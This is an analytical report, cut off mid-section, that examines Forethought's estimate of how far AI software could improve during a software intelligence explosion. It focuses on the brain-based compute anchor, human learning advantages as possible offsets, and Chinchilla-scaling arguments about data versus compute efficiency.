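# Human learning advantages in estimates of how far AI software can improve

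## How the software ceiling is estimated from the human brain

A software intelligence explosion is a hypothetical period of very fast AI progress in which AI systems improve AI software, become better at improving it, and repeat the cycle without any new computer chips. "Software" here means everything except the chips: learning algorithms, training data, adjustments made after the main training run, and tools built around the finished model. In *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, written for the research organisation Forethought, Eth and Davidson (2025) argued that this loop could plausibly speed up as it runs. The loop starts when a company begins using AI that can fully automate AI research, which they called ASARA (AI Systems for AI R&D Automation).

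No software could make a pocket calculator think as well as a top expert, and for any fixed set of chips there is some best efficiency that AI software could reach. This report calls that limit the software ceiling, and Forethought calls it "effective limits". An AI system's headroom is the distance from its software to the ceiling. In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, Davidson and Houlden (2025) combined an estimate of ASARA's headroom with estimates of how fast ASARA would do research. They concluded that a software intelligence explosion has roughly a 60% chance of compressing more than three years of AI progress into less than one year, and roughly a 20% chance of compressing more than ten.

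Researchers measure training compute in FLOP, which are single arithmetic operations by a computer. Effective compute is the number of FLOP used in training multiplied by the efficiency of the software, so making the software ten times more efficient has the same effect as using ten times as many chips. One order of magnitude (OOM) is a factor of ten, so 3 OOMs are a factor of 1,000. Effective compute for AI development has recently grown about tenfold a year, so Davidson and Houlden treat one OOM of headroom as one year of AI progress at the recent pace. By their estimate, ten years of progress within a year requires, among other things, a ceiling more than 10 OOMs above ASARA.

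Nobody knows where the ceiling is, so Davidson and Houlden use the human brain as a reference point. They estimate how much less efficiently ASARA learns than a person, then how much more efficiently the best possible software could learn than a person, and add the two gaps.

### From ASARA to the human learner

The estimate of the brain's computing power comes from Carlsmith (2020), *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes*, written for the funder then called Open Philanthropy. Carlsmith consulted more than 30 experts and considered four methods of estimation. He thought it more likely than not that 1e15 FLOP per second (a 1 followed by 15 zeros) is enough to perform tasks as well as the human brain. Davidson and Houlden multiply that rate by 30 years, or about 1e9 seconds, to get a human baseline of 1e24 FLOP, which on this estimate is the compute a brain uses in 30 years of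 learning.

Davidson and Houlden assume that ASARA is trained with 1e28 FLOP, a tenth of what the research group Epoch AI thinks the biggest lab could use for a training run by the end of the decade. That is 10,000 times the 1e24 FLOP for a person's learning, so ASARA learns 4 OOMs less efficiently than a person. They call this "a very toy calculation".

The division makes sense only if the two learners end up equally good. Davidson and Houlden therefore assume that a FLOP spent running the trained ASARA does as much AI research, on average, as a FLOP in a human expert's brain. This fits their more exact definition of ASARA, as AI that can replace every researcher at a company with 30 equally capable copies, each thinking 30 times as fast. For a company with 1,000 researchers, that is equivalent to 900,000 human brains (1,000 × 30 × 30). With 1e21 FLOP per second, the company could run the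 equivalent of a million brains at 1e15 FLOP per second each. Training ASARA on the same chips with 1e28 FLOP would take about four months.

Both numbers in the division are uncertain, so Davidson and Houlden widen the gap to 2–6 OOMs. A higher estimate of the brain's compute shrinks the gap, because it implies that people learn less efficiently than assumed. If the brain does 1e16 FLOP per second, for example, the human baseline rises to 1e25 FLOP and the gap falls to 3 OOMs. Holding ASARA's training at 1e28 FLOP, the range of 2–6 covers brains from 1e17 down to 1e13 FLOP per second, and at 1e19 this part of the headroom would disappear. Carlsmith's work does not rule out a figure that high; he put the chance that matching the brain takes more than 1e21 FLOP per second at under 10%.

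### Seven gains beyond the human learner

Human learning is not optimal either. Davidson and Houlden list seven ways in which AI could learn more efficiently than a person and give a range of improvement factors for each. The factors multiply, so the last two columns below convert each range into orders of magnitude (OOMs), which can be added.

| Gain over the human learner | Factor | OOMs, low end | OOMs, high end |
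|---|---|---|---|
| More data | 10–100,000 | 1.00 | 5.00 |
| More relevant data | 3–10 | 0.48 | 1.00 |
| Better data quality | 3–300 | 0.48 | 2.48 |
| Freedom from the brain's physical constraints | 3–100 | 0.48 | 2.00 |
| Variation between humans | 3–10 | 0.48 | 1.00 |
| Better learning algorithm | 3–30 | 0.48 | 1.48 |
| Coordination | 3–10 | 0.48 | 1.00 |
| All seven together | about 7,300 to 9e13 | about 3.9 | about 13.95 |

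More data has the widest range of any factor and accounts for over a third of the total at the high end. The reasoning is that a brain has far more connections than a lifetime of experience can properly train, at least if the scaling rules for language models also apply to brains.

The factor of 3 in the row for relevant data comes from comparing a machine-learning expert, who does at most eight hours of focused study of her subject a day, with an AI that could study it around the clock. The true factor is plausibly much larger, because the expert also spent part of her schooling on unrelated subjects such as poetry and history.

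Davidson and Houlden observe that people learn much faster when an outstanding communicator has put real effort into the material. They think AI could curate even better material, including demonstrations of work well above any human's level. Forethought's later post, *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026), explains that developers can extract good data from experts and from the things people have built, but only up to the level of the best humans. Above that level, AI has to construct the data from scratch, which takes thinking time and scarce compute. The post treats this as a one-time slowdown, so it affects how fast AI software improves more than how far it can improve. It does make the 300x end of the row look hard to reach.

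The next row covers physical constraints. The brain's signals travel slowly through a three-dimensional organ. It cannot reuse the same weights (the adjustable numbers in a network) in several places, as the transformer design behind today's language models can. Each synapse also changes in response to what happens nearby, whereas the standard method of training AI adjusts an entire network at once. Davidson and Houlden say the gain from removing these constraints is hard to know, but guess "maybe 3-100X".

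The estimate uses variation between humans as evidence that the brain has room for improvement. Combining the best mutations in one person, and making more changes of the same kind, might add over 100 IQ points. In a rough conversion, doubling the computation of a human lifetime of learning corresponds to about 30 IQ points, so 100 points correspond to a little over three doublings, or 10x the compute.

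A better learning algorithm than the brain's may be possible because evolution searches blindly and leaves oddities behind, such as the giraffe nerve that runs down the neck and back up to end close to where it started. The brain's learning algorithm also has to fit into the human genome, which holds about 1e9 bits, while an algorithm that AI writes could be longer. In the limit, developers could write knowledge directly into a system so that it wouldn't have to learn it.

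Unlike the other six, coordination is a property of teams. People share ideas through language, which is slow and loses information, while copies of an AI might share their internal activations directly. That could well make a large group of AIs more capable, but coordination doesn't fit well in a tally of how efficiently an individual learner turns compute into skill.

### From 14 OOMs to a total of 6–16

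After rounding, the seven rows put the ceiling 4–14 OOMs above the human learner. Davidson and Houlden thought the top of this range was extremely high and saw some risk that they had counted the same gain in more than one row, so they lowered it to 10 without changing any row. Overlaps are easy to find. For example, adjusting an entire network at once is both an escape from the brain's constraints and a better learning algorithm. Overlaps also inflate the low end of the range, but Davidson and Houlden left that at 4.

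Another reason for the cut, which they do not give, is that a total of 14 OOMs requires all seven gains to be at the top of their ranges. If the gains are independent and each is uniformly distributed over its range in OOMs, their sum centres on 8.9 and has a 90% chance of falling between about 6.6 and 11.2. Both ends of the 4–10 range look cautious by comparison, though this calculation is no more reliable than the guesses that go into it.

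Davidson and Houlden use these OOMs to measure how much more capable an AI could become with the same training compute. Each OOM is the gain in capability that would previously have required ten times the compute. Reductions in the compute needed to match ASARA's abilities are a separate matter and may run out much sooner, since nobody could train human-level AI on the compute that GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 model, uses for a single pass through its network. The first part of the estimate blurs this distinction a little, because it compares how efficiently ASARA and the brain reach the same skill. Counting the result as room for greater capability assumes that the brain's efficiency would hold up in a learner with 10,000 times the brain's compute budget.

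Adding 2–6 OOMs to 4–10 gives ASARA a headroom of 6–16 OOMs. Davidson and Houlden treat every value in this range as equally likely in their simulations, so the median is 11. They equate this range to 6–16 years of AI progress at the recent pace. In their model, research becomes less productive as software nears the ceiling, so progress slows well before it stops. A variant of the model has the same ceiling but starts from weaker AI than ASARA, so they add 3 OOMs and use a headroom of 9–19.

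Davidson and Houlden themselves raise the doubt that gains this large would far exceed any in the record of AI so far. Epoch AI found that training efficiency for GPT-2, a 2019 language model, rose by 2 OOMs in three years, and found no much larger gain over any period. But that record covers savings at a fixed level of ability, where Davidson and Houlden expect less room for improvement, so it is weaker evidence against a high ceiling than it first seems.

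Forethought had published a rounder figure earlier in 2025, in *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025). The paper started from GPT-6, then a future model, and assumed that the step from GPT-4 to GPT-6 would be as large as the step from GPT-2 to GPT-4. This gave a training run of 1e29 FLOP, 5 OOMs above the human baseline. Adding gains beyond the brain of 4–12 OOMs gave a midpoint of about 13 OOMs, and the later range of 4–10 gives about 12. The upper end of the older 4–12 range was an addition error, which a reader corrected to 14. The midpoint of 12 is higher than the median of 11 for ASARA because the training run is larger. The paper also has separate limits for better chips and for making more of them, which don't apply when the chips stay fixed.

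### The human side of the ledger

Davidson and Houlden make two points in the brain's favour, both in the row on physical constraints. They write that AI escapes the brain's constraints, but that the chips that first train human-level AI will have their own, for instance around memory access. AI chips largely store numbers apart from the circuits that do the arithmetic, so they have to move the numbers back and forth. They also point out that evolution developed the brain's hardware and software together, which cannot happen during a software intelligence explosion because AI researchers have to write for existing chips.

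Neither remark is quantified, so nobody outside the project can tell whether the row's range of 3–100x would have been the same without them or wider, such as 3–1,000x. Both remarks are also about hardware, while the human strengths a psychologist would name first are about learning.

The list omits four human learning advantages. Humans are born with evolved priors, built-in tendencies to expect some patterns rather than others before seeing any data. They explore actively with their bodies, choosing what to look at, push or drop next. Other people teach them. They also keep learning throughout life, picking up new skills on the job without losing old ones or starting again from scratch. The list includes some related features, but only as handicaps. The genome appears as a tight limit on the length of the brain's learning algorithm, though it also carries the priors. The outstanding communicator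 appears as evidence of how poor ordinary human data are, and language appears as a slow channel between colleagues.

The way Davidson collected the gains may explain some of this. He wrote under the forum version of *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be* that he interviewed people about ways efficiency could improve beyond the brain's and how big they guessed the gains would be, then had others review the results. People answering that question have little reason to mention what a child does better than a machine.

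In its post on data bottlenecks, Forethought expects the first AI that matches human researchers to do so through numbers, speed and knowledge, while still needing much more data than a person to learn a new skill. It expects later AI to catch up with people on this too. The same assumption is implicit in the estimate of the software ceiling. A person who becomes an expert on 1e24 FLOP has evolved priors, a body, teachers and a lifetime of uninterrupted learning, so the 2–6 OOMs between ASARA and the human learner already include whatever those four advantages are worth. Davidson and Houlden count the whole gap as room for AI software to improve.

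## When a human advantage lowers the ceiling

Davidson and Houlden count the whole gap as room for improvement, which is right if AI software can eventually acquire everything that makes people efficient learners. If it can't, the ceiling is lower than they estimate. An offset is the part of a human learning advantage, measured in OOMs, that AI software could not obtain with the chips and time the estimate assumes.

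A large advantage can have a small offset. Suppose that people born without evolved priors would need 100 times as much compute to become experts, so that these priors are worth 2 OOMs to a person. If developers could give AI equally good priors, the offset would be zero. If the best priors they could build saved only a factor of ten in compute, the offset would be 1 OOM.

How much of a human advantage software could obtain depends on what the advantage consists of. It may be a property of the brain's algorithm, such as a rule for changing synapses that gets more out of each operation than the standard method of training AI. Software could copy a rule like that, so the advantage would not lower the ceiling.

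An advantage may also come from an input that the human baseline of 1e24 FLOP leaves out, such as evolution's search for the brain's design, the work of parents and teachers, or the feedback a child gets from the physical world when she drops a cup. The offset then depends on the resources AI would need to replace that input.

Some human advantages may depend on things that no software could supply, and these lower the ceiling by their full amount. Eth and Davidson define a software intelligence explosion as one that uses only existing chips, so it cannot include gains that require a new kind of chip.

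### The accounting

With offsets included, the estimate becomes:

Headroom = gap to human learning + gains beyond the brain − offsets

Davidson and Houlden's midpoint estimates are 4 orders of magnitude for the gap and 7 for the seven gains. They subtract no offsets, so the total headroom is 11 orders of magnitude.

A human advantage should be subtracted from the headroom only to the extent that developers can't reproduce it in AI, because the gap between people and AI already includes what the advantage is worth. In the example above, a person without evolved priors would need 1e26 FLOP to become an expert instead of 1e24, so ASARA, with its 1e28, would be only 2 OOMs behind her instead of 4. The other 2 OOMs of the gap are there because people have good priors and ASARA doesn't. If developers find priors as good as ours, they close those 2 OOMs, and the headroom is still 11. If they get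 halfway, it is 10, and if they make no progress, it is 9.

The gap is also a net figure, because ASARA has strengths of its own, such as having read far more than any person could. If human advantages were worth 6 OOMs and ASARA's strengths were worth 2, the gap would be 4. If ASARA could obtain none of the human advantages, the offsets would be 6 OOMs, which is more than the gap. The formula still gives a sensible answer, 4 + 7 − 6 = 5, because ASARA already has 2 of the 7 OOMs of gains beyond the brain and can gain only the remaining 5.

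### What the brain proves

The estimate starts from the brain because the brain is an existence proof, an example that shows something is possible. A commenter named Thomas used the same reasoning on the Effective Altruism Forum, in reply to *Exponential AI takeoff is a myth*, a post arguing that AI would soon run into limits on chips, algorithms and data. He wrote that people learn from far fewer examples than language models, so they are "an existence proof for more sample efficient algorithms". His point was about data, while Davidson and Houlden's comparison is about compute.

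The compute version goes back to a draft report by Ajeya Cotra, then at Open Philanthropy, on when transformative AI might arrive. According to Epoch AI's *Grokking bioanchors*, Cotra treated the brain as a proof of concept, reasoning that whatever amount of compute "trained" the brain can train a general intelligence. Epoch AI adds that it isn't obvious what to count as that compute, and Cotra offered six answers. One, the lifetime anchor, counts the computation a single brain performs while growing up. Another, the evolution anchor, counts all the computation evolution has performed since the first neurons.

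A sceptic can use the second answer against the first:

1. The brain proves that 1e24 FLOP is enough to produce a human expert.
2. It does so only with the help of inputs that the 1e24 FLOP leaves out.
3. AI would have to pay for those inputs.
4. Therefore the software ceiling is lower than the estimate puts it.

**Is 1e24 FLOP enough?** The neuroscientist suggested two reasons why the brain might look more efficient than it is, or more efficient than AI can be. Its hardware may do more computing than the usual estimates count, for example in the dendrites, the branches through which a neuron receives signals. Or its architecture may be better, because its signals loop back through the network, while the image-recognition networks he compared it with send signals only one way. Neither reason helps the sceptic's case much. The range of 2–6 OOMs already allows for uncounted computing in the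 dendrites, so subtracting it again would count it twice, and software could copy a better architecture.

Cotra gave the lifetime anchor a weight of only 5%, according to Steven Byrnes in *Brain-inspired AGI and the “lifetime anchor”*. But her report estimated the compute needed to develop a transformative model with the architectures and algorithms of 2020, according to Ahuja and Schmidt in *Revisiting the Evolution Anchor in the Biological Anchors*. Someone can think that 2020's methods would need far more than a brain's lifetime of compute and also think that the best possible methods would need less.

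The most serious challenge to the existence proof is that evolution may have done much of the brain's training beforehand. In transfer learning, developers take a network that has already learned one task and adapt it to another using very little compute. If you counted only the adaptation, the network would seem to learn extremely fast. The neuroscientist suggested that evolution may have "pre-programmed" our brains in a similar way, so that childhood is only the fine-tuning, and pointed out that many animals function well from their first day. If so, the existence proof is weaker, because the brain never was a blank slate. *Forecasting*, a textbook chapter from the French AI safety centre CeSIA, makes the same comparison, describing the evolution anchor as treating evolution as a form of "pre-training".

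The comparison fails because a baby inherits much less than a fine-tuned network, which starts with nearly all of its trained weights. A baby's genome holds about 1e9 bits and an adult brain has about 1e14 synapses. With one inherited bit for every 100,000 synapses, evolution can't have specified trained connections one at a time. It could have passed on a wiring plan, a learning rule and a set of things to find interesting, and even short instructions like these can be very valuable if they were hard to find. The neuroscientist didn't go as far as the sceptic's conclusion either, and thought that people would probably find a better algorithm.

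The sceptic also has to count inputs the same way for both learners. The 1e28 FLOP that trains ASARA leaves out the work of everyone who wrote the text it learns from, just as the 1e24 FLOP leaves out the work of a child's teachers. An input that both learners get, and that neither figure includes, can't lower the ceiling for one of them. The inputs that matter are those that people get but AI would have to do without or spend resources to get.

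In *Against evolution as an analogy for how humans will create AGI*, Byrnes argues that AI development would not have to repeat evolution's search. In the analogy he prefers, the human genome corresponds to the code that developers write, learning within a lifetime corresponds to training, and an adult's thinking corresponds to the trained model. Evolution has no counterpart because engineers do the design work. Similarly, people who wanted to build machines with flapping wings studied birds and aerodynamics and experimented, rather than running an evolutionary search over designs.

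Byrnes also argues that learning algorithms in particular suit human designers. He considers automated search the best way to produce a program that takes little compute to run but is extremely complicated, such as an image classifier, which has to capture what trucks look like from every side. Learning algorithms work by simple, general principles, and a single run can occupy a supercomputer for weeks, so trying out millions of candidates would take an enormous amount of compute. Byrnes allows that developers might still search automatically over a handful of settings, such as the number of layers. He adds that evolution took so long to produce civilisation partly because early humans had no reason to share ideas if nobody was listening, or to listen if nobody was sharing. AI programmers start with a culture that is already full of ideas.

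This seems convincing for the learning rule, but less so for the rest of what evolution supplied. Byrnes expects developers to ignore most of the brain outside the learning algorithm, including the part that calculates rewards, and to write their own reward function and improve it by trial and error. If evolved rewards do much to steer children towards useful experience, that trial and error could be long and expensive. Developers also can't count on searching far more efficiently than evolution did. Another forum post, *Evolution is dumb and slow, right?*, points out that evolution does a lot more than randomly corrupt working code. For example, some bacteria carry genes for taking in DNA that has already worked in other bacteria. But search efficiency matters only if developers have to search, and Byrnes claims they mostly don't.

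Feedback from the physical world is harder to replace. *A concern about the evolutionary anchor of Ajeya Cotra's report* objects that the evolution anchor leaves out the computing resources needed to simulate the environment in which the animals evolved, which would be far greater than those needed to store text or run an Atari game. The post considers it reasonable to ignore them for the lifetime anchor, assuming that training environments will resemble the ones developers use today. That seems right for a system that learns mainly from text. A system that had to learn as a toddler does would need either robots or a very good simulator, and either would add to the cost of training.

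### Costs paid once and costs paid every time

Whether an uncounted input lowers the ceiling depends heavily on how often developers would have to supply it to AI. Suppose that a search for good priors takes F FLOP and that developers reuse the result in N training runs, each of which uses C FLOP itself. Each run's share of the search is then F/N, which lowers the ceiling by log10(1 + F/(N × C)) OOMs.

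If a search takes 1e30 FLOP and only one run of 1e28 FLOP uses the result, the total is 101 times the run's own compute, a loss of 2 OOMs. If a thousand such runs use the result, each run's share of the search is 1e27 FLOP, a tenth of its own compute, and the loss falls to 0.04 OOMs. Extra compute that recurs in every run doesn't shrink this way. If every run needed nine times its own compute to simulate an environment, the loss would be 1 OOM however many runs there were.

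Much of the learning that every person has to repeat would need to happen only once for AI. Every child has to go to school, but a company can train one model, copy it a million times, and reuse the stored data for the next model. Feedback on the learner's own choices is harder to reuse, because a recording of someone else dropping a cup doesn't show what would have happened if the learner had thrown it.

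An AI that lacks an input can also train for longer without it, as ASARA does. The offset is therefore the smaller of the compute the advantage saves and the compute the most efficient substitute would add to a run. For example, if evolved priors save a person 2 OOMs, their absence can lower the ceiling by at most 2 OOMs, even if evolution's search for them took a billion billion times as much compute as a human lifetime.

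Compute that is used only once can be counted twice in another way. In Davidson and Houlden's model, finding better software already takes research effort and compute for experiments, and a search for good priors is one of those experiments. The compute used in the search should lower the returns parameter r, the number of times software efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort doubles, but it should not also lower the ceiling.

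### A ceiling with a deadline

One reader who commented on the estimate took the limits to be those of "what's possible with arbitrarily powerful technology". Davidson and Houlden mean something close to that, but they keep the chips fixed. Their ceiling has no deadline, whereas their headline forecasts are about how much progress fits into a year or into four months.

The same human advantage can have no offset in the long run and a substantial one within a year. The AI company in Davidson and Houlden's example trains with 1e21 FLOP per second, or about 3e28 FLOP a year. The 1e30 FLOP search that was negligible when spread over a thousand runs would take this company about 30 years. A search of 1e28 FLOP would take four months and leave time for only two full-size runs that year. Splitting the search between them would add 50% to the compute each run uses, a loss of about 0.18 OOMs.

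An estimate of the ceiling should subtract only the offset that would remain with no deadline. Obstacles that only take time to overcome should count against the speed of progress instead. Davidson and Houlden treat one such obstacle this way in a variant of their model, in which AI companies have to train new systems from scratch. Each time software progress doubles in speed, training has to take half as long, which uses up one doubling of software efficiency. The results barely change, with a 19% chance of fitting at least ten years of progress into one year with retraining and 17% without it. But better software can always shorten a training run, and it can't speed up physical events such as a cup falling.

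A permanent offset, by contrast, slows progress from the beginning. The model assumes that r falls steadily as software improves, halving by the time software is halfway to the ceiling in OOMs. With a lower ceiling, r drops below 1 sooner, and progress stops accelerating sooner.

### Four test cases

A learning rule that software could copy has no offset in the long run, but it might have one within a year. In the comments under his post on the lifetime anchor, Byrnes imagines ten copies of a brain-like AI each spending an hour on something different, such as reading a book about trucks or building a sandcastle in virtual reality. He cautiously assumed that developers could not merge what the copies learned into one model as good as if it had done all ten things in turn, since a human brain can't learn from parallel lives. In that case, a learner that thinks 30 times as fast as a person would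 need a whole year to take in 30 years of experience, even though the chips in the example could perform the 1e24 operations in 17 minutes.

Evolution's search only needs to be done once. If Byrnes is right, human researchers can replace most of it, and whatever they find stays available for every later training run. The human advantage then lowers the ceiling only to the extent that it comes from evolved priors that researchers can neither work out nor feasibly search for. The ceiling assumes researchers have as long as they need, so this reduction should be smaller than in a forecast for a single year.

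The 1e24 FLOP figure leaves out human teachers, but the compute needed to replace them is fairly easy to bound. If an AI learner had a private tutor that used as much compute as a human brain for all 30 years' worth of learning, the tutor would add another 1e24 FLOP. That would double the compute, so the offset is at most 0.3 OOMs, and less if several learners share the tutor. The tutor itself has to be trained only once. This works only while a tutor exists who is better than the pupil, but a human learner would also have no teacher for skills that no person or AI has yet. Davidson and Houlden acknowledge that their assumptions may be too aggressive because AI may need significant compute to generate good data.

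The brain's hardware developed together with its software, which is the clearest case of an offset because the estimate keeps AI chips fixed. The brain stores its memories in the same synapses that do its computing. An algorithm that relied on this might leave an AI chip idle most of the time, waiting for data from memory, and rewriting the software would not move the memory.

The offset is separate from the brain's advantage in energy efficiency, because the headroom is measured in FLOP, regardless of how much energy they take. Davidson estimated in the forum discussion that the brain performs about 5e13 FLOP per joule, and Davidson and colleagues put today's chips at about 1e13, which would make the brain about five times as efficient. Davidson and colleagues think better chip technology could add about 2 OOMs within the current paradigm, and about 6 in total if it approached Landauer's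 limit, the least energy that physics allows for erasing a bit. Those gains would come in a different kind of intelligence explosion, in which AI redesigns chips as well as software.

The size of the hardware offset on today's chips is hard to estimate. If Davidson and Houlden already allowed for part of it in their guess of 3–100x for the brain's physical constraints, subtracting that part again would double-count it.

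## Learning from little data and learning with little compute

People could be more data-efficient learners than AI, meaning they need less experience to reach a given skill, or more compute-efficient, meaning they need less computation, or both. A learner can be efficient in one way but not the other. For example, a student who spends a year thinking about one textbook uses little data but a lot of computation.

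The software ceiling is a limit on compute efficiency, but most of the evidence that people learn well is about learning from little data. Davidson and Houlden assume that a brain has about 1e14 synapses (the connections between neurons) and takes in about 1e9 data points in 30 years, or one per second. A sceptic about AI can point out that becoming an expert from so little experience is remarkable. Davidson and Houlden conclude from the same numbers that the brain has far too little experience for its size, so they expect a gain of 1–5 orders of magnitude from more data.

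### The Chinchilla scaling law

Their argument relies on a finding about language models. Developers train a language model by adjusting its parameters (also called weights) so that it gets better at predicting the next token (a word or part of a word) in a text. Training takes about 6 FLOP per parameter per token, so a developer with a fixed compute budget must choose between training a large model on a little text and training a small model on a lot.

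Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, looked for the best compromise. They trained over 400 models, with 70 million to 16 billion parameters, on 5 billion to 500 billion tokens, and fitted this formula to the results:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

L is the loss, which measures how badly a model predicts the next token. N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. E is the loss that even a perfect predictor would have, because text is never completely predictable. The other two terms are the loss added by having too few parameters and the loss added by training on too little text.

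Reaching a given loss takes the least compute when the two penalties are about equal. Since α and β are also nearly equal, the best number of tokens per parameter hardly changes with the amount of compute, as *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) derives. That number is about 20. Hoffmann and colleagues tested this by training Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. An older model, Gopher, had used the same compute for 280 billion parameters and 300 billion tokens. Chinchilla correctly answered 67.6% of the questions in a broad set of exams, and Gopher 60.0%.

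*Chinchilla Scaling* (Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues, 2024) corrected the formula's constants by refitting it to 240 of the results, reconstructed from a published chart. The original fitting procedure had stopped too early, and its constants implied about 70 tokens per parameter, which contradicted the rest of the 2022 paper. The new constants imply about 20.

### Reworking the 4.5 OOMs

At 20 data points per synapse, a brain would need 2e15 data points, which would take more than 60 million years to receive at one per second. Davidson and Houlden think brains are plausibly undertrained because no animal lives long enough to take in enough data.

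In an appendix, they use the Chinchilla law to estimate how little compute a model would need to match the brain's loss. Repeating the calculation with N = 1e14, D = 1e9 and the original constants gives the brain a penalty of 0.007 for its size and 1.12 for its lack of data. Almost all of its avoidable loss comes from too little experience, so extra synapses would barely help. The table compares the brain with the model that reaches the same total penalty using the least compute, and with the best model trainable on the brain's compute.

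| Learner | Parameters | Data points | Training FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brain | 1e14 | 1e9 | 6e23 |
| Cheapest match, original constants | 3.5e8 | 8.3e9 | 1.7e19 |
| Cheapest match, refitted constants | 2.9e8 | 7.0e9 | 1.2e19 |
| Best use of the brain's compute | 6.7e10 | 1.5e12 | 5.8e23 |

With the original constants, the match that needs the least compute uses about 35,000 times less than the brain, a saving of 4.5 orders of magnitude. This agrees with the calculation Tamay Besiroglu did for the appendix. The refitted constants give a saving of 4.7 orders of magnitude. The brain's 6e23 FLOP is 6 × N × D, which happens to be close to the human baseline of 1e24 FLOP that Carlsmith's work on the brain produced by a completely different method.

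The sceptic and Forethought are both right about this table. The brain uses about an eighth as much data as the AI system that matches it with the least compute, but tens of thousands of times as much compute.

### What collecting the gain would require

Matching the brain with less compute takes only seven or eight times a person's data. But Davidson and Houlden count their OOMs as extra capability from the same compute, which takes far more data. The last row of the table comes from Hoffmann and colleagues, who estimated that the best model for 5.8e23 FLOP would be trained on 1.5 trillion tokens, 1,500 times as many data points as a person gets.

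The gain shrinks if less data is available. If developers had only ten times a person's data and spent the same compute on a network with a tenth as many parameters as the brain has synapses, the formula would give a gain of about 2 OOMs. With a hundred times a person's data, it would give about 3.5 OOMs.

Forethought lists more relevant data and better data as separate gains, so reaching the full total would take 1,500 times as much data, nearly all of it relevant and most of it better than what an outstanding teacher provides. The gains probably overlap. Besiroglu and colleagues mention a 2024 finding that the best number of tokens per parameter is lower when the data are better, which suggests that a learner with excellent data gains less from more of it.

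ASARA would probably have plenty of data. The estimate assumes 1e28 FLOP for ASARA, close to the 1.3e28 FLOP that Hoffmann and colleagues projected for training a 10-trillion-parameter model on 216 trillion tokens. Even with that much data, ASARA would be 4 orders of magnitude less efficient than a person.

If a lack of data sets the person back 4.5 OOMs and she is still 4 OOMs ahead of ASARA, her other advantages must be worth about 8.5 OOMs. The more undertrained the brain is, the more the estimate relies on AI software acquiring those other advantages. If it could acquire only half of the 8.5 OOMs, the offset would be more than 4 OOMs. Some of the advantages may also be worth less to a learner with plenty of data. Evolved priors, for example, help most when there is little evidence, so the gains from priors and from more data may not fully add together.

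### Why the law may not hold for a brain

Davidson and Houlden acknowledge that the brain might follow a completely different scaling law. The brain is well outside the range of the experiments behind this law. It has about 6,000 times as many synapses as the largest model had parameters, and its 1e9 data points are a fifth of the smallest amount of text used.

The brain also has only one data point for every 100,000 synapses. Besiroglu and colleagues found that the formula fitted badly only for the five models with the fewest tokens per parameter, all below 0.4. These models had losses up to 70% higher than those of models with similar compute budgets. A language model with the brain's proportions might therefore learn even less than the formula predicts. People learn a great deal, which suggests that the brain follows a different curve.

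The Chinchilla formula may have the wrong form, because it adds the penalties for limited model size and limited data as if they were independent. *Skaling* (2026) compares it with a law that links the two. On one collection of training runs, the linked law's error was 0.47 when extrapolating to other model sizes, compared with 1.48 for the Chinchilla formula. When extrapolating to other amounts of data, the errors were 0.88 and 1.98 respectively. The linked law was hardly better furthest from the fitted data, where a brain would be (2.32 against 2.46).

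The estimated compute saving also depends heavily on what counts as a data point. In *The data black hole at the center of AI* (2026), podcast host Dwarkesh Patel guesses that all the senses together deliver tens to hundreds of billions of tokens by adulthood. If a brain takes in 1e10 data points, the least compute that can match it is about 1e21 FLOP, 3 OOMs below the human baseline. If it takes in 1e11, the minimum is about 7e22 FLOP, only about 1 OOM below. Forethought's whole range of 1–5 OOMs could come from uncertainty about the number of data points alone.

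Another problem is that the formula predicts loss, while the headroom is about skill. The formula gives a brain a loss of 2.8, the same as a language model with 350 million parameters and much worse than Chinchilla's 1.9. That may be roughly right for predicting text. *Human-like Neural Nets by Catapulting* (2024), a speculative essay, notes that even GPT-2 seems to beat people at guessing the next token. But GPT-2 can't do research, and a model trained with 1.7e19 FLOP to match a brain's loss won't be able to either.

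The same essay offers another interpretation of the brain's proportions. It proposes that training an enormous network on a small, varied and heavily filtered dataset, with very large adjustments at each step, could lead to solutions that generalise as well as people do. Such a learner would be efficient in both data and compute. It would perform poorly until late in training and memorise little, which would also explain why people remember less than language models do. Researchers could test the idea by training models with trillions of parameters for relatively few steps. The author considers the idea unlikely. If it were right, AI software could copy the method, so there would be no offset, but the brain would be less undertrained than it looks and the gain from more data would be smaller.

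### How large the human lead in data is

Patel's term for data efficiency is sample efficiency, meaning how little data a learner needs in a field before it can work fluently there. He estimates that a person hears and reads about 2,000 words an hour. At 16 waking hours a day, that comes to about 210 million words by the age of 18, and he uses a round figure of 200 million tokens. He writes that frontier models train on tens to hundreds of trillions of tokens, "close to a million fold difference". Developers of several open models have published figures of 15 to 40 trillion tokens, which is 75,000 to 200,000 times Patel's figure for a person. People therefore learn from about 5 orders of magnitude less language data than these open models, and perhaps nearly 6 orders of magnitude less than models with the largest training sets.

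The comparison between humans and AI models is based on the data each received, though both could have managed with less. BabyLM, an annual challenge that began in 2023, limits models to human amounts of text. *BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual* (Gul, Cotterell and colleagues, 2026) describes two standard tracks, with limits of 100 million and 10 million words, and adds a new track in English, Dutch and Chinese. At 2,000 words an hour, a child would take in 100 million words in under nine years.

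The challenge lets entrants go through the text ten times and use as much compute as they like, according to *Squeezing More from Limited Data with Recursive Transformers* (2026). It therefore rewards data efficiency regardless of how much compute is used. In the 2025 round, the winner on language tasks in the 10-million-word track hid some of the words and trained the model to fill them in, changing which words it hid as training went on. Other strong entries trained the model both to fill in hidden words and to predict the next word. These methods change what the model practises and don't depend on new chips.

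In BabyLM's standard tracks, researchers compete on "specific syntactic benchmarks" (*A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax*, 2026), which test, for example, whether a model prefers a grammatical sentence to an ungrammatical one. But the human lead that matters most for the software ceiling is in learning to do expert work. A person who has taken in 200 million tokens can also learn to run a laboratory. Good results on child-sized data make it less likely that grammar needs trillions of words, but they can't show how much data it takes to produce an expert.

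### How much of the lead is real

One reply to such comparisons is that most of the human lead disappears when both learners start from the same point. This reply has several parts, which account for very different amounts of the lead.

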